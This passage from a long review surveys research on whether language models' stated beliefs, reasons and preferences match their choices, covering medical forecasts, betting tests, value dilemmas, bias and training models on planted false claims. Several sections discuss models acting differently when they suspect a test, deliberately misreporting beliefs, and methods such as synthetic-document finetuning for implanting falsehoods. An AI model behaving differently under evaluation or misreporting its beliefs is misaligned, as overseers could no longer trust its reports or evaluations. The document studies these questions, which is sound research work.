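Reports must therefore also guide decisions. As the reported chance of illness rises, the model should shift towards actions that suit ill patients better than healthy ones. If treatment were one of only two options, the share of patients treated should never fall as the report rises. If there is a third option, such as declining to decide, the investigators can't be sure where it ranks. They sort the reports into five groups from lowest to highest and give each of the three actions a weight between 0 and 1. They then look for weights that make the weighted average rise from each group to the next. Suppose the model rules out the disease 70 per cent of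 the time in one group, declines 20 per cent and diagnoses it 10 per cent, and in the next group the figures are 50, 30 and 20. With weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, the average rises from 0.20 to 0.35. The model's score is its smallest rise under the most favourable weights, and a negative score means no weights make the average rise at every step.

A model that passes both tests behaves like some near-rational agent that believes what the model reports. Yamin and colleagues prove that an investigator can't conclude anything stronger from reports and decisions on a single task without assuming something about utilities. So the tests would not detect a model that deliberately misreported its beliefs and could make its decisions fit those reports.

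### Results on four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases from each of four tasks. The table shows the percentage by which adding the model's decision to its report reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition. A negative figure means adding the decision made the prediction slightly worse.

| Task | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
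|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural heart disease | 18.4 | 9.9 | 22.4 | 14.6 |
| Colic in crying infants | 6.3 | 6.9 | −3.5 | 11.1 |
| Fever in children | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Diabetes | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 30.1 |
| Average | 6.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 15.2 |

A separate statistical test found that the reports omitted some information in all sixteen combinations, though the reduction in error was reliably above zero in only half of them. Adjusting the reports to improve their calibration didn't help, because relabelling 30 per cent as 40 per cent adds no information about which patients are ill.

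GPT-5 with high reasoning left out the least on average, 4.9 per cent, which is smaller than the gap in the example above. Llama, the weakest model, left out about three times as much. This fits the conclusion that discrepancies are small in the strongest models, but the evidence for a trend is weak, because DeepSeek-R1 did worse than Llama on heart disease and the margin of error on its average runs from about −5 to 15 per cent.

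The stated probabilities did better at guiding decisions. In nine of the sixteen combinations of model and task, choices clearly changed in the same direction as the stated probabilities. In six more, the data were consistent with choices never changing in the opposite direction. Only Llama on the fever task failed outright, by a small margin. No model clearly passed on the diabetes task, which makes the near-zero figures for that task less impressive, because the decisions may have added nothing to the stated probabilities as a result of barely varying with the patient's risk.

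A model can also fail the sufficiency test without leaving anything out on purpose. Suppose it estimates a patient's risk at 45 per cent, but the number it reports varies between conversations. The patients for whom it reports 30 per cent will then include some whose risk it estimates at 45 per cent, and decisions based on the estimate will favour them. When the models answered the same question repeatedly, the probabilities they reported typically varied by 9 to 11 percentage points, so this noise could explain part of the gap.

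### Bets, penalties and blocked paths

Older models showed much larger mismatches when they had to bet. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how likely various future events were. In a separate prompt, they gave the models an imaginary $100 to bet at probabilities taken from the forecasting site Metaculus, and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. A model that gives an event a 70 per cent chance should bet on it if the Metaculus probability is 50 per cent, but against it if that probability is 80 per cent. Each model chose the side favoured by its stated probability at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models often placed most of their bets on the other side.

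Most of the models understood the task, since six of the seven always picked the better side when the researchers offered bets on a fair coin at lopsided odds. A sensible forecaster would take the market's figure into account, but this does not explain bets on the wrong side, because a model that moved from 70 per cent towards the market's 50 would still back the event. Random error cannot explain why a model would choose the wrong side more than half the time. The models also mostly chose the same sides whether the prompt told them to maximise their money or a utility that grows more slowly as money increases. Something other than their stated confidence therefore guided the bets fairly consistently.

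Stated confidence predicted models' behavior somewhat better in two other experiments. In one, models answering trivia questions could call a search tool if they were unsure. They generally used it more when their confidence was low, though for some models confidence and tool use were almost unrelated. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models tended to back down more often on answers they had been less confident about, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed this pattern most consistently.

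Pal and colleagues also found that better-calibrated models were hardly more consistent. The correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17 across their experiments. Seven models are too few to measure the correlation precisely, but the result agrees with the example of the 30 per cent patients, in which a perfectly calibrated report still left out what guided the decision.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, used penalties instead of bets. A model earned one point for a right answer, lost λ points for a wrong one, and scored zero if it declined to answer. If its confidence is c, answering is worthwhile only if

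c ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

The threshold for answering is 50 per cent with a penalty of 1 and about 99 per cent with a penalty of 100. But as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, the models kept answering nearly all questions, even very hard academic ones. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference. GPT-5 mini's average stated confidence on the hardest questions was 67 per cent. When the penalty was 10 or more, its decisions matched the rule only about a quarter of the time.

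The scores improved when a simple program applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence. The researchers take this to mean that the models had useful information and failed to use it. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the program may have helped mainly by making the models answer less often. On the hardest questions, even the improved scores were below zero, so a model that never answered would have done better than any of them.

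The models may also not have cared about the points. A choice reveals little about belief until we know what the chooser wants, as with the walkers at the frozen lake. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another study by Yamin and colleagues, which found that models tend to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting the ones a user specifies. A model that strongly prefers answering to declining could be acting on its stated confidence while ignoring the penalty in the prompt.

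That excuse is less plausible in tasks where the action achieves nothing. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small maze described in text. In three examples, it walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly said the way was blocked. The researchers also tried to measure the gap over 3,194 moves. They used the model's internal activity to estimate where it believed it was, and its past moves to estimate which squares it valued. By this measure, the gap shrank by about two-fifths after the model had reasoned. However, the estimated values predicted only 29 per cent of its moves before reasoning and 45 per cent after, while random guessing among four directions would get 25 per cent. The three examples are therefore easier to interpret than the overall figures.

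### One estimate behind many answers

A mismatch between one report and one decision could mean that the model has no settled estimate, or that it has one and expresses it imperfectly. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by asking for many answers about the same unknown. They used 500 cases in each of three settings. The unknown was whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result. For each case they collected sixteen answers in separate conversations: three judgments of how likely something was and thirteen decisions.

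Many of the decisions were the same choice in different words. One prompt told the model to screen a patient if the chance of kidney disease was at least a third. Another said that missing a case was twice as bad as screening someone healthy. A third offered a bet that won two points if the patient had the disease and lost one if not. All three should lead to the same decision. If p is the chance of disease, the bet gains points on average only when 2p − (1 − p) is above zero, which again means p is above a third.

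Smolin and Wilder then assumed that each case has a single hidden number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, their model says that

log(P/(1 − P)) = α + β log(z/(1 − z)),

where P is the chance of a "yes". The number β is positive and controls how sharply decisions depend on the hidden belief, and α shifts the point at which "yes" becomes more likely than "no". Both can differ between prompts, but z must stay the same for all sixteen answers. The researchers estimated z for a new case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

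For the most capable of the nine models the researchers tested, the formula's predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The predictions remained accurate when the researchers fitted the formula to two of the three wordings, or two of the three settings, and applied it to the third. Adding a second hidden number did not improve them. The plain question about probability was also a good measure of z. In the best models, it provided more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

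Weaker models were less predictable and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was worded differently. Suppose a model screens patients whenever its hidden estimate is above 0.35 but accepts the equivalent bet only above 0.60. For a patient at 0.50, it will screen but refuse the bet, even though both choices depend on the same estimate. The higher threshold for the bet may just reflect an aversion to betting. This could explain some of the mismatches in the betting experiments. The strongest model tested for this effect, GPT-5.6 Terra, mostly avoided it and acted at thresholds close to those in its instructions.

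This is the best evidence so far that some models have the stable tendencies Schwitzgebel requires for belief*, though only for a narrow kind of question. Each prompt named the unknown and told the model to reason before answering, so a capable model could work out a new probability each time and compare it with the threshold. It might not do so in a long task where nobody pointed out what was uncertain.

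Smolin and Wilder also ran a version of the sufficiency test with z instead of a single report. In capable models, decisions then added little information about the truth beyond z, less than 5 per cent on their measure. We would expect this if noisy reports caused much of the earlier failure. But they calculated z from all sixteen answers, including the decisions being tested, which makes the test easier to pass.

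### Forecasts that contradict each other

Even if a model acts on its reported probabilities, they may be inconsistent with each other. The statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that a set of probabilities is consistent if and only if no combination of bets at those odds guarantees a profit. A combination that does is called a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured inconsistency by treating a model's probabilities as prices and calculating the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked.

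In one example, a model gave a 40.00 per cent chance that a stock's return the next day would be slightly negative and a 38.33 per cent chance that it would be slightly positive. It gave 81.67 per cent for either outcome, although the separate probabilities add up to 78.33. If bets were priced at these probabilities, a trader could buy one on each separate outcome and sell one on the combination. If each winning bet paid a third of a dollar, she would make about 1.1 cents whatever the stock did. This figure also measures the model's inconsistency, since the smallest correction that removes the contradiction moves each of the three probabilities by about 1.1 percentage points.

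On fourteen questions about the next day's return, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. More consistent models also tended to forecast more accurately. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, was the most consistent of the fifteen, ahead of the newer Claude and GPT models in the comparison. Irrelevant remarks made it less consistent. Adding "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" had this effect, and adding a casual guess that the probability was around 70 per cent had a larger one.

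Repeating each question and averaging the answers reduced the inconsistency only a little, because 95 per cent of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical every time. But the inconsistency almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar put all fourteen questions in one prompt. This could mean that the model works out each answer separately and has no complete set of probabilities to draw on, or only that it made the numbers consistent when it produced them together.

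Whether stated probabilities are consistent with one another is a separate question from whether they guide decisions. A forecaster could give consistent probabilities and ignore them when acting, and people often act on probabilities that don't add up. Yamin and colleagues found a similar separation in their medical tasks. If a model thinks a patient is 60 per cent likely to be male, and puts the risk of disease at 40 per cent for a man and 20 per cent for a woman, it should put the patient's overall risk at 32 per cent. Models often broke this rule, including some whose reports had done well in the comparison with decisions.

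### Which entity holds the belief

A report and a decision that disagree are contradictory only if they come from the same believer. Juliet is clearly one person when she praises equality and then grades unfairly, but in the medical experiments the report and the decision came from separate conversations. If the model reasoned its way to a different estimate in each, the report and the decision might each have matched the estimate reached in its own conversation.

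Smolin and Wilder describe three things that might hold the beliefs. The first is the underlying model, the fixed set of numbers produced by training and used in every conversation. The second is a single instance, which is the model together with the text of one conversation. The third is something in between, such as the model while it plays a character, or persona.

To compare the model with its instances, the researchers branched conversations partway through. For each of 30 cases in each setting, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the unknown was, without having to settle on a number. They then sampled five independent answers to a question about the probability after each piece of reasoning. If the estimate belonged entirely to the underlying model, the answers shouldn't depend on which piece of reasoning they followed.

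It mattered a good deal. About half of the variation in answers about the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. For example, suppose the average answers after different pieces of reasoning have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and answers after the same piece also have a standard deviation of 10 around their own average. The share of the variation due to the reasoning is then

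10²/(10² + 10²) = 0.5.

In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder collected all sixteen answers after each piece of reasoning. Reports and decisions generally predicted each other better when both followed the same reasoning, sometimes by a wide margin, but they still predicted each other fairly well when they followed different reasoning. Instances of the model therefore share many beliefs about a case, presumably because they have the same training and have read the same description, and each adds to those beliefs as it reasons.

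What the reasoning adds may be slight. If it says that a patient looks low-risk, later answers may be similar simply because the model stays consistent with text it has just read. People do something similar when they reread their notes, and a dispositionalist would count the resulting tendency as belief either way. A representationalist would want to know whether the text changed a stored estimate or only the next answer.

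Even a single instance may not keep the same estimate throughout its reasoning. Okcu and colleagues made the maze model choose a direction immediately at many points in its reasoning. Its preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through. An investigator who interrupted it early would therefore often have found a different preference from the one it finally acted on.

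Branching also suggests a better way to compare reports with decisions, which is to copy one piece of reasoning and ask for the report in one copy and the decision in another. This prevents the model from simply making its decision match the number it has just given, as it can when both come from the same conversation. It also avoids the differences in reasoning that may arise between entirely separate conversations. However, it measures only the beliefs of instances that have reasoned in that particular way.

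Which entity's beliefs matter depends on who is asking. A doctor using a model wants to know the estimate in her own conversation, because it will shape the advice she gets. A developer deciding whether to release the model needs to know how estimates vary over thousands of conversations. Neither can assume that a persona has the same beliefs as the model that plays it. Smolin and Wilder didn't test personas, but their method could be extended to them. An investigator could instruct a model to answer as a cautious doctor in some conversations and as a gambler in others. If, across many conversations, the doctor persona's reports predicted that persona's decisions much better than the gambler's reports did, there would be some reason to attribute the beliefs to the characters. The investigator would also have to check that the instructions had changed the model's estimates and not just its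 willingness to take risks.

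## Language models' stated reasons and preferences compared with their choices

A language model that recommends a drug to a doctor will give a reason if asked, but something else may have driven the choice. To find out, an investigator has to estimate what drove the choice without relying on the model's explanation.

### Inferring a reason from other choices

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) based such an estimate on the model's other choices. They gave models hundreds of problems with two options, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Neither option was ever better on all four. In one set, the options were drugs rated on efficacy, safety, durability and adherence. The model had to choose the drug that would do most for patients over five years and name the attribute that mattered most.

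For each model, Freedman and Toni then fitted a formula to its choices on 400 of the problems:

log(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄,

where P is the chance of choosing option A, each d is the number of levels by which A beats B on one attribute, and each β is the weight that the model's choices imply for that attribute. Multiplying β by d gives the attribute's contribution. The attribute that contributes most to the option the formula predicts is the inferred driver of the choice. Here is an example with invented weights.

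| Attribute | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Weight | Contribution to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | high | medium | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Safety | high | low | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Durability | low | high | −2 | 0.6 | −1.2 |
| Adherence | medium | high | −1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The contributions add up to 1.9, so if β₀ is zero, the model has an 87 per cent chance of choosing drug A. The inferred driver is safety because, although efficacy has a larger weight, the two drugs differ more in safety.

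Freedman and Toni tested the formula on new problems about drugs, public policy and software, using four models, each run with more and with less reasoning. It predicted 80.4 per cent of the models' choices, compared with 69.2 per cent for a rule that weighted all attributes equally. The reason a model gave matched the factor inferred to have driven its choice only 61.0 per cent of the time.

That figure makes the models' reasons look worse than they are. When the formula predicts the wrong option, the inferred driver is a point in favour of the option the model rejected, so a sensible reason for the actual choice can't match it. If models always named a point in favour of what they chose, at most 80.4 per cent of their reasons could match, and 61.0 is about three-quarters of that. Other mismatches are close calls. In the example, a model that named efficacy would count as wrong, though efficacy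 contributed almost as much as safety. When Freedman and Toni defined the driver by the option the model chose, the named reason differed from the driver in 42 per cent of the closest quarter of cases and 11 per cent of the clearest quarter.

On the other hand, a model doesn't need much self-knowledge for its stated reason to match its choices. The chosen option is better on at most three attributes, and often on only one or two, so a model could match fairly often by naming any one of them.

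### Removing the reason

If an attribute drove a choice, hiding it should often change the choice. Freedman and Toni tried this in 314 cases where the stated reason differed from the inferred driver. The model switched options 59 per cent of the time when they deleted the ratings for the inferred driver, and 36 per cent of the time when they deleted those for the stated reason. Setting both options' ratings to "medium" instead gave similar figures, 60 and 31 per cent. Some of these switches would have happened anyway, because the models didn't always make the same choice when a problem was repeated, but that should affect both figures about equally. When the stated reason and the inferred driver differ, the inferred driver is usually the better guide to what would change the model's choice.

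The driver that the formula identifies is still an estimate, because the formula assumes that the model adds up separate contributions. Suppose a model rejects any drug with low safety and considers efficacy only if both drugs remain. A weighted sum might predict most of its choices. But if drug B is low on both safety and efficacy, while drug A is medium on safety and high on efficacy, the model will reject B for its safety and the formula may identify efficacy as the driver. Freedman and Toni tried two more flexible formulas, which identified the same driver as the first in 96 and 93 per cent of cases. This agreement is reassuring, but all three formulas were fitted to the same choices. The deletions are a more independent check because they produce choices that were not used to fit the formula.

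The weights may also be evidence of what a model believes. The prompt sets the goal of improving patients' health, so a model that adopts this goal and gives safety a large weight acts as if it believes safety matters a great deal to health. Freedman and Toni call this "superficial belief", after Schwitzgebel's superficialism, and claim only a weak form of it that applies to choices like these. By Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief*, a model would have the belief* only in part if it chose as if safety mattered most but regularly said that efficacy did.

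### How people explain their own choices

People can also be wrong about why they acted as they did. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which people's behaviour changed for reasons they couldn't report. In one, Philip Zimbardo and colleagues asked people to repeat a learning task while receiving painful electric shocks. People given a poor reason to continue learned faster and reacted less physically to the shocks than people given a good reason. The usual explanation is that those with a poor reason justified continuing by deciding the shocks weren't so bad, but they didn't report significantly less pain. In another experiment, people who wrote essays against their own opinions often came to agree with what they had written. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion.

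Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their responses by inferring a plausible cause, not by observing their own thinking. These explanations are correct when the real cause happens to be obvious.

The same could be true of language models. In one version of the drug problems, Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, and the models named it in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. But a model could avoid naming packaging because nobody thinks it matters to health, without knowing anything about how it had made the choice. An investigator could test this by showing a second model the two drugs and the first model's choice, and asking it to guess the reason. If the guesses matched the attribute inferred to have driven the choice as often as the first model's explanations did, those explanations would contain nothing that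 an outsider couldn't work out.

Later critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly couldn't report. A reanalysis of one of Nisbett's related experiments found clear evidence that people could report them. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson conceded in 2002 that the original claims were too far-reaching.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) re-examines Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment, in which shoppers chose among identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the right, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason. The article argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might report accurately that she compared the knit of each pair and liked the last one best, without knowing that its position made it seem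 better. This is a fair criticism of anyone who concludes that people know nothing about how they decide. It matters less for predicting the shopper's next choice, since she will probably pick the pair on the right again.

### General principles and particular cases

A model may also endorse a general principle and then choose against it. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, and compared the answers with the models' choices in specific situations. They use economists' terms for the two, stated preferences and revealed preferences. The share of responses favouring a principle differed between answers and choices by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model would show a gap of 37 points if, for example, it endorsed a principle in 90 per cent of the wordings but followed it in 53 per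 cent of the situations.

Some of these differences are not contradictions. GPT-4.1 said it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It would swerve a car into one pedestrian to avoid hitting five, but not into two. A person could consistently accept one death to save five people but refuse to accept two.

In another case, GPT-4.1 said that people care more about a partner's looks than about money. When the prompt told it that it was Peter, it chose a very attractive woman who earned $70,000 over an average-looking one who earned $90,000. When it was Kate, who had the same looks and income as Peter and a similar choice between two men, it chose the higher earner. Kate's choice alone doesn't contradict the model's claim about people in general, but the difference between the two choices is more revealing because only the genders had changed. Yet when Gu and colleagues asked the model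 to explain Kate's choice, it cited compatibility and financial stability and never mentioned gender.

Gu and colleagues planned to include Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the comparison but left it out because it stayed neutral on about 84 per cent of the general questions, even though the prompts told it to pick an answer. It did choose in many of the specific situations. Leaving it out was reasonable, since it had stated few preferences to compare, but the averages therefore describe only models that picked answers to the general questions.

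### What a model does when it may stay neutral

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the effect of neutrality. They tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. Each model gave its stated preferences by comparing pairs of values in the abstract, and its revealed preferences by choosing what to do in 3,000 dilemmas where values conflicted. The researchers ranked the values in each set of answers and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

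The correlations between the models' answers to abstract questions and their choices in dilemmas varied widely when the models had to choose every time. The correlations rose markedly when the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions but still had to choose in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the models could stay neutral in the dilemmas too, the correlations for many of them fell to around zero or below.

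Both changes arise partly because Mahajan and colleagues discarded neutral answers before calculating the rankings. Suppose a model strongly favours truthfulness over creativity but has no preference between privacy and respect. If it has to choose between privacy and respect, it may pick whichever comes first, and this arbitrary answer will count as much as its strong preference for truthfulness. Letting it stay neutral removes the arbitrary answer. But some models stayed neutral in nearly all of the dilemmas, so any ranking of their choices would be based on a few unusual cases. For these models, a low correlation is poor evidence that they act against their values. A model that said "depends" to both kinds of question would be consistent but would have no rankings to compare.

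Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before presenting the dilemmas. This seldom brought the model's choices closer to the ranking, and it made the Claude models less consistent. A list of 16 values may be hard to apply to a dilemma, but we would also expect this result if the stated ranking was not guiding the choices.

Anyone who claims that a model "really" prefers one thing to another should therefore specify how the model was asked. A forced choice shows which option the model picks when it can't abstain, which is useful to know if it will face such choices in practice. An investigator should attribute a preference in any stronger sense only if the model keeps choosing the same option when the wording and order change, when it could stay neutral, and when it has to give up something else it wants. A model that fails these tests may have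 no general preference about the matter, much as Juliet may neither quite believe nor quite disbelieve that the races are equally intelligent. Neutral answers also need interpreting. Gu and colleagues suspect that Claude's neutrality came from training meant to avoid criticism. If so, it would be a policy about what to say and might hide a preference that shows in the model's choices.

### Stereotypes that models reject when asked

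Developers have trained models to reject racist and sexist statements, so social bias is a natural place to look for differences between models' answers and their choices. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 with direct questions, such as which of two unemployed people, one black and one white, hadn't worked hard enough to keep a job. GPT-4 answered 98 per cent of these questions by saying that there was no way to tell.

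Bai and colleagues then tested GPT-4 and seven other models from 2023 and 2024 indirectly. The first test adapts the Implicit Association Test but doesn't measure speed. The model reads a list of words and writes one of two names or group labels beside each. If the names are Julia and Ben and the words are about weddings or offices, the score is

(share of Julia's words that are about weddings) + (share of Ben's words that are about offices) − 1.

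If Julia gets six wedding words and two office words, and Ben gets the reverse, the score is 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. An even split scores 0 and a completely stereotyped one scores 1. The models were biased on 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested. In one run, GPT-4 wrote "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones.

In the second test, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, then chose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. It also tended to recommend candidates with African, Asian, Hispanic and Arabic names for clerical jobs and candidates with white-sounding names for supervisory ones. The bias was weaker when it considered one person at a time. For example, when asked whether a female student should study science, it said yes 91 per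 cent of the time.

The word lists are weak evidence of belief. The instructions give the model no basis for sorting the words except common associations, so it may treat the task as a request to reproduce those associations. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even simple programs that only track which words occur together show associations resembling people's. No one would say that such a program holds beliefs about women and weddings.

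The job recommendations are harder to dismiss. GPT-4 may have had no view about which candidate was better and used the stereotype to break a tie, as a model might when it has to choose between privacy and respect. But if every tie breaks the same way, the same people get the worse job each time, and a dispositionalist would count this against the model's egalitarian answers. Bai and colleagues also found that GPT-4 made more stereotyped decisions when its word lists were more stereotyped, but it did both tasks in a single prompt, so it may have been continuing the pattern it had started.

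GPT-4's answers and decisions look rather like Juliet's. But Juliet reached her opinion by reading the research, whereas GPT-4 may have learned to recognise questions about prejudice and answer them correctly. That would explain why its answers to those questions were egalitarian but its answer to a question about workshops, which doesn't look like a question about prejudice, was not.

A reminder can bring a model's words and choices closer together. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its word associations when asked whether it could be wrong, much as Ben smacks his forehead when a passenger mentions the bridge. But the question implies that there is a mistake to find, so an investigator should also ask it about unbiased lists and see whether the model also reports bias in them. Reasoning before answering may help too, though *Inference-Time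 Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* reports only a selective reduction.

### What models report about themselves

A model's stated preferences can sometimes be compared with its choices, though not with an independent fact such as a patient's diagnosis. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, asked three Claude models hundreds of times what they wanted to talk about. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often mentioned consciousness. Each model then explored a virtual environment with four rooms of letters addressed to it. One room had letters on the topics it had named, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model.

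The table shows the average percentage of letters each model read in the room with its own topics. A model with no preference would average about 25%.

| Model | No coins involved | Own topics cost the most | Own topics paid the least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42 | 36 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55 | 28 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26 | 27 | 19 |

When no coins were involved, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 mostly acted as their statements suggested they would, and Sonnet 3.7 did not. In the second condition, it cost 20 coins to enter the room with the model's own topics and 2 to enter the room with criticism. Tagliabue and Dung argue that even 25 per cent suggests a strong preference at ten times the price. But the coins had no other use, and Opus 4 still had at least 128 of its 200 coins at the end of every session with a recorded total, so it never had to give up anything to read what it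 liked. In the third condition, where the critical letters paid most, Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins, largely by repeatedly leaving and re-entering that room.

Naming a topic and walking to a room are quite different tasks, so agreement between them is some evidence that a model has a stable preference, meaning a lasting tendency to choose those topics. Both choices may come from a single habit learned in training, such as writing about consciousness whenever the model can choose the subject, but a habit that broad is much of what a dispositionalist means by a preference.

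A match between a model's stated preferences and its choices does not show whether the model feels anything, since both measures can be tracking the same tendency to choose. A music program, for example, could announce that it favours jazz and then play mostly jazz without enjoying any of it. Tagliabue and Dung say that their tests measure preferences and not conscious experience, and they ask how well off a model is only on the assumption that it can be well or badly off at all.

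The second experiment used a wellbeing questionnaire with 42 statements about matters such as autonomy and purpose in life. Each model rated every statement in a separate conversation. Its ratings were consistent with one another, even though half of the statements were worded in the opposite direction, but irrelevant changes to the prompt shifted the total score considerably. On a scale from 42 to 294, Opus 4 averaged 178 normally and 204 when it had to put its answers in a code block. Sonnet 3.7 rose from 210 to 253 when it first had to read and rate an unrelated conversation between two people on a park bench. If the score measured a lasting state of the model, such changes shouldn't affect it this much. The consistency within each version of the prompt suggests that each prompt reliably led the model to describe itself as a particular kind of character.

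Most other commercial models couldn't take part because they refused to answer 80 to 100 per cent of the time. Tagliabue and Dung attribute this to training that discourages models from describing themselves in emotional terms. They point out that if a developer rewards a model for denying that it has feelings, its denials are no evidence that it lacks them. The same reasoning applies to claims of suffering from a model trained to make them.

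### When a model suspects a test

So far, choices have served as a check on words, but an agent can also change its choices to suit an observer. Juliet might grade more fairly for a term if she knew that a researcher was comparing her grades. The researcher would then learn more about what Juliet thought he wanted than about how she usually grades.

When Tagliabue and Dung were trying out versions of the critical letters, Opus 4 often suggested that someone was testing its reasoning, psychology or ethics. It did not do this in the actual experiment, perhaps because the final letters challenged its values less directly. Tagliabue and Dung also cite Meinke and colleagues (2024) as evidence that leading models can sometimes detect an evaluation and change their behaviour in response.

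A model's choices may not reveal its preferences if it suspects that it is being tested. Suppose a model declines to read a confidential file. It may value privacy highly, or it may think that an evaluator is watching and that declining is the right answer. As with the walkers at the frozen lake, the same action fits different combinations of belief and goal, but here the belief is about the experiment itself. Tagliabue and Dung reply that their models had little reason to put on an act, because nobody had told the models which room to prefer. This makes an act less likely, but a model that suspected its character was being tested might still guess that letters about consciousness would make a better impression than repetitive tasks.

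An investigator can check whether a model is performing for an evaluator by giving it the same decision in two settings, one with obvious signs of a test and one that looks like ordinary work. If the model protects the file only in the first, its choice there depended on the signs of a test. If it protects the file in both, it may have a stable preference for privacy, or it may have taken both settings for tests. Reading what the model wrote before choosing could help distinguish these two explanations, but a model can suspect a test without saying so.

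## Tests on models trained to hold a known false belief

When a model's words and choices disagree, an investigator seldom knows what the model actually believed, so she can't easily check which of her tests to trust. Some researchers avoid this problem by training a model to believe a falsehood they have chosen. Suppose they pick the claim that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A model that has only learned to repeat the claim will say 450°F when someone asks about cakes, but one that believes it should also use 450°F in work where nobody has mentioned the claim. Little else in the model's training supports baking cakes at 450°F, so the number is unlikely to appear for some other reason.

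The researchers know which false belief they tried to teach, but nobody has an independent way to confirm that the model holds it. They need other models for comparison, such as one that never encountered the claim in training and one that is only pretending to accept it.

### Three ways to implant a falsehood

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false claims in Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the claims into four grades of plausibility:

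- Nine were egregious, such as the cake claim, or the claim that New Zealand has a third main island.
- Five were subtle, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane.
- Five concerned events shortly before the model's training data ended, such as the claim that Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022.
- Five concerned later events, which the training data could not contradict. One was that the Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024.

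For each claim, the researchers prepared a description of a world in which it was true, with supporting details and consequences. They then tried three methods. Prompting puts the claim in the model's instructions and leaves the model unchanged. Claude wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each claim, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. Direct editing alters a small part of the model so that, for instance, it links the best temperature for baking cakes to 450°F.

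The third method, synthetic document finetuning, continues the model's training on text that presents the claim as true. Another language model wrote 40,000 documents for each claim, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages, because a model trained on the documents alone tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

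### Stating a claim and using it

A model can answer "450" to a question about cakes just by repeating a sentence from its training, so Slocum and colleagues gave it less direct tasks. They had it write code for a smart oven, which needs a temperature even though nobody has asked for the right one. They also asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries and for a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Ovens that run hotter may wear out sooner, so the false claim should affect the estimate, but only if the model combines it with what it knows about ovens. The same kind of inference would help distinguish a physicist who believes that trees serve animals from one who merely associates the two.

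Claude judged whether each answer better fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out answers too vague to classify. The table shows the broad pattern for each method, including the challenges described below.

| Test | Prompting | Direct editing | Document training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the claim in practical tasks | Usually, but less for egregious claims | Seldom | Usually, but less for egregious claims |
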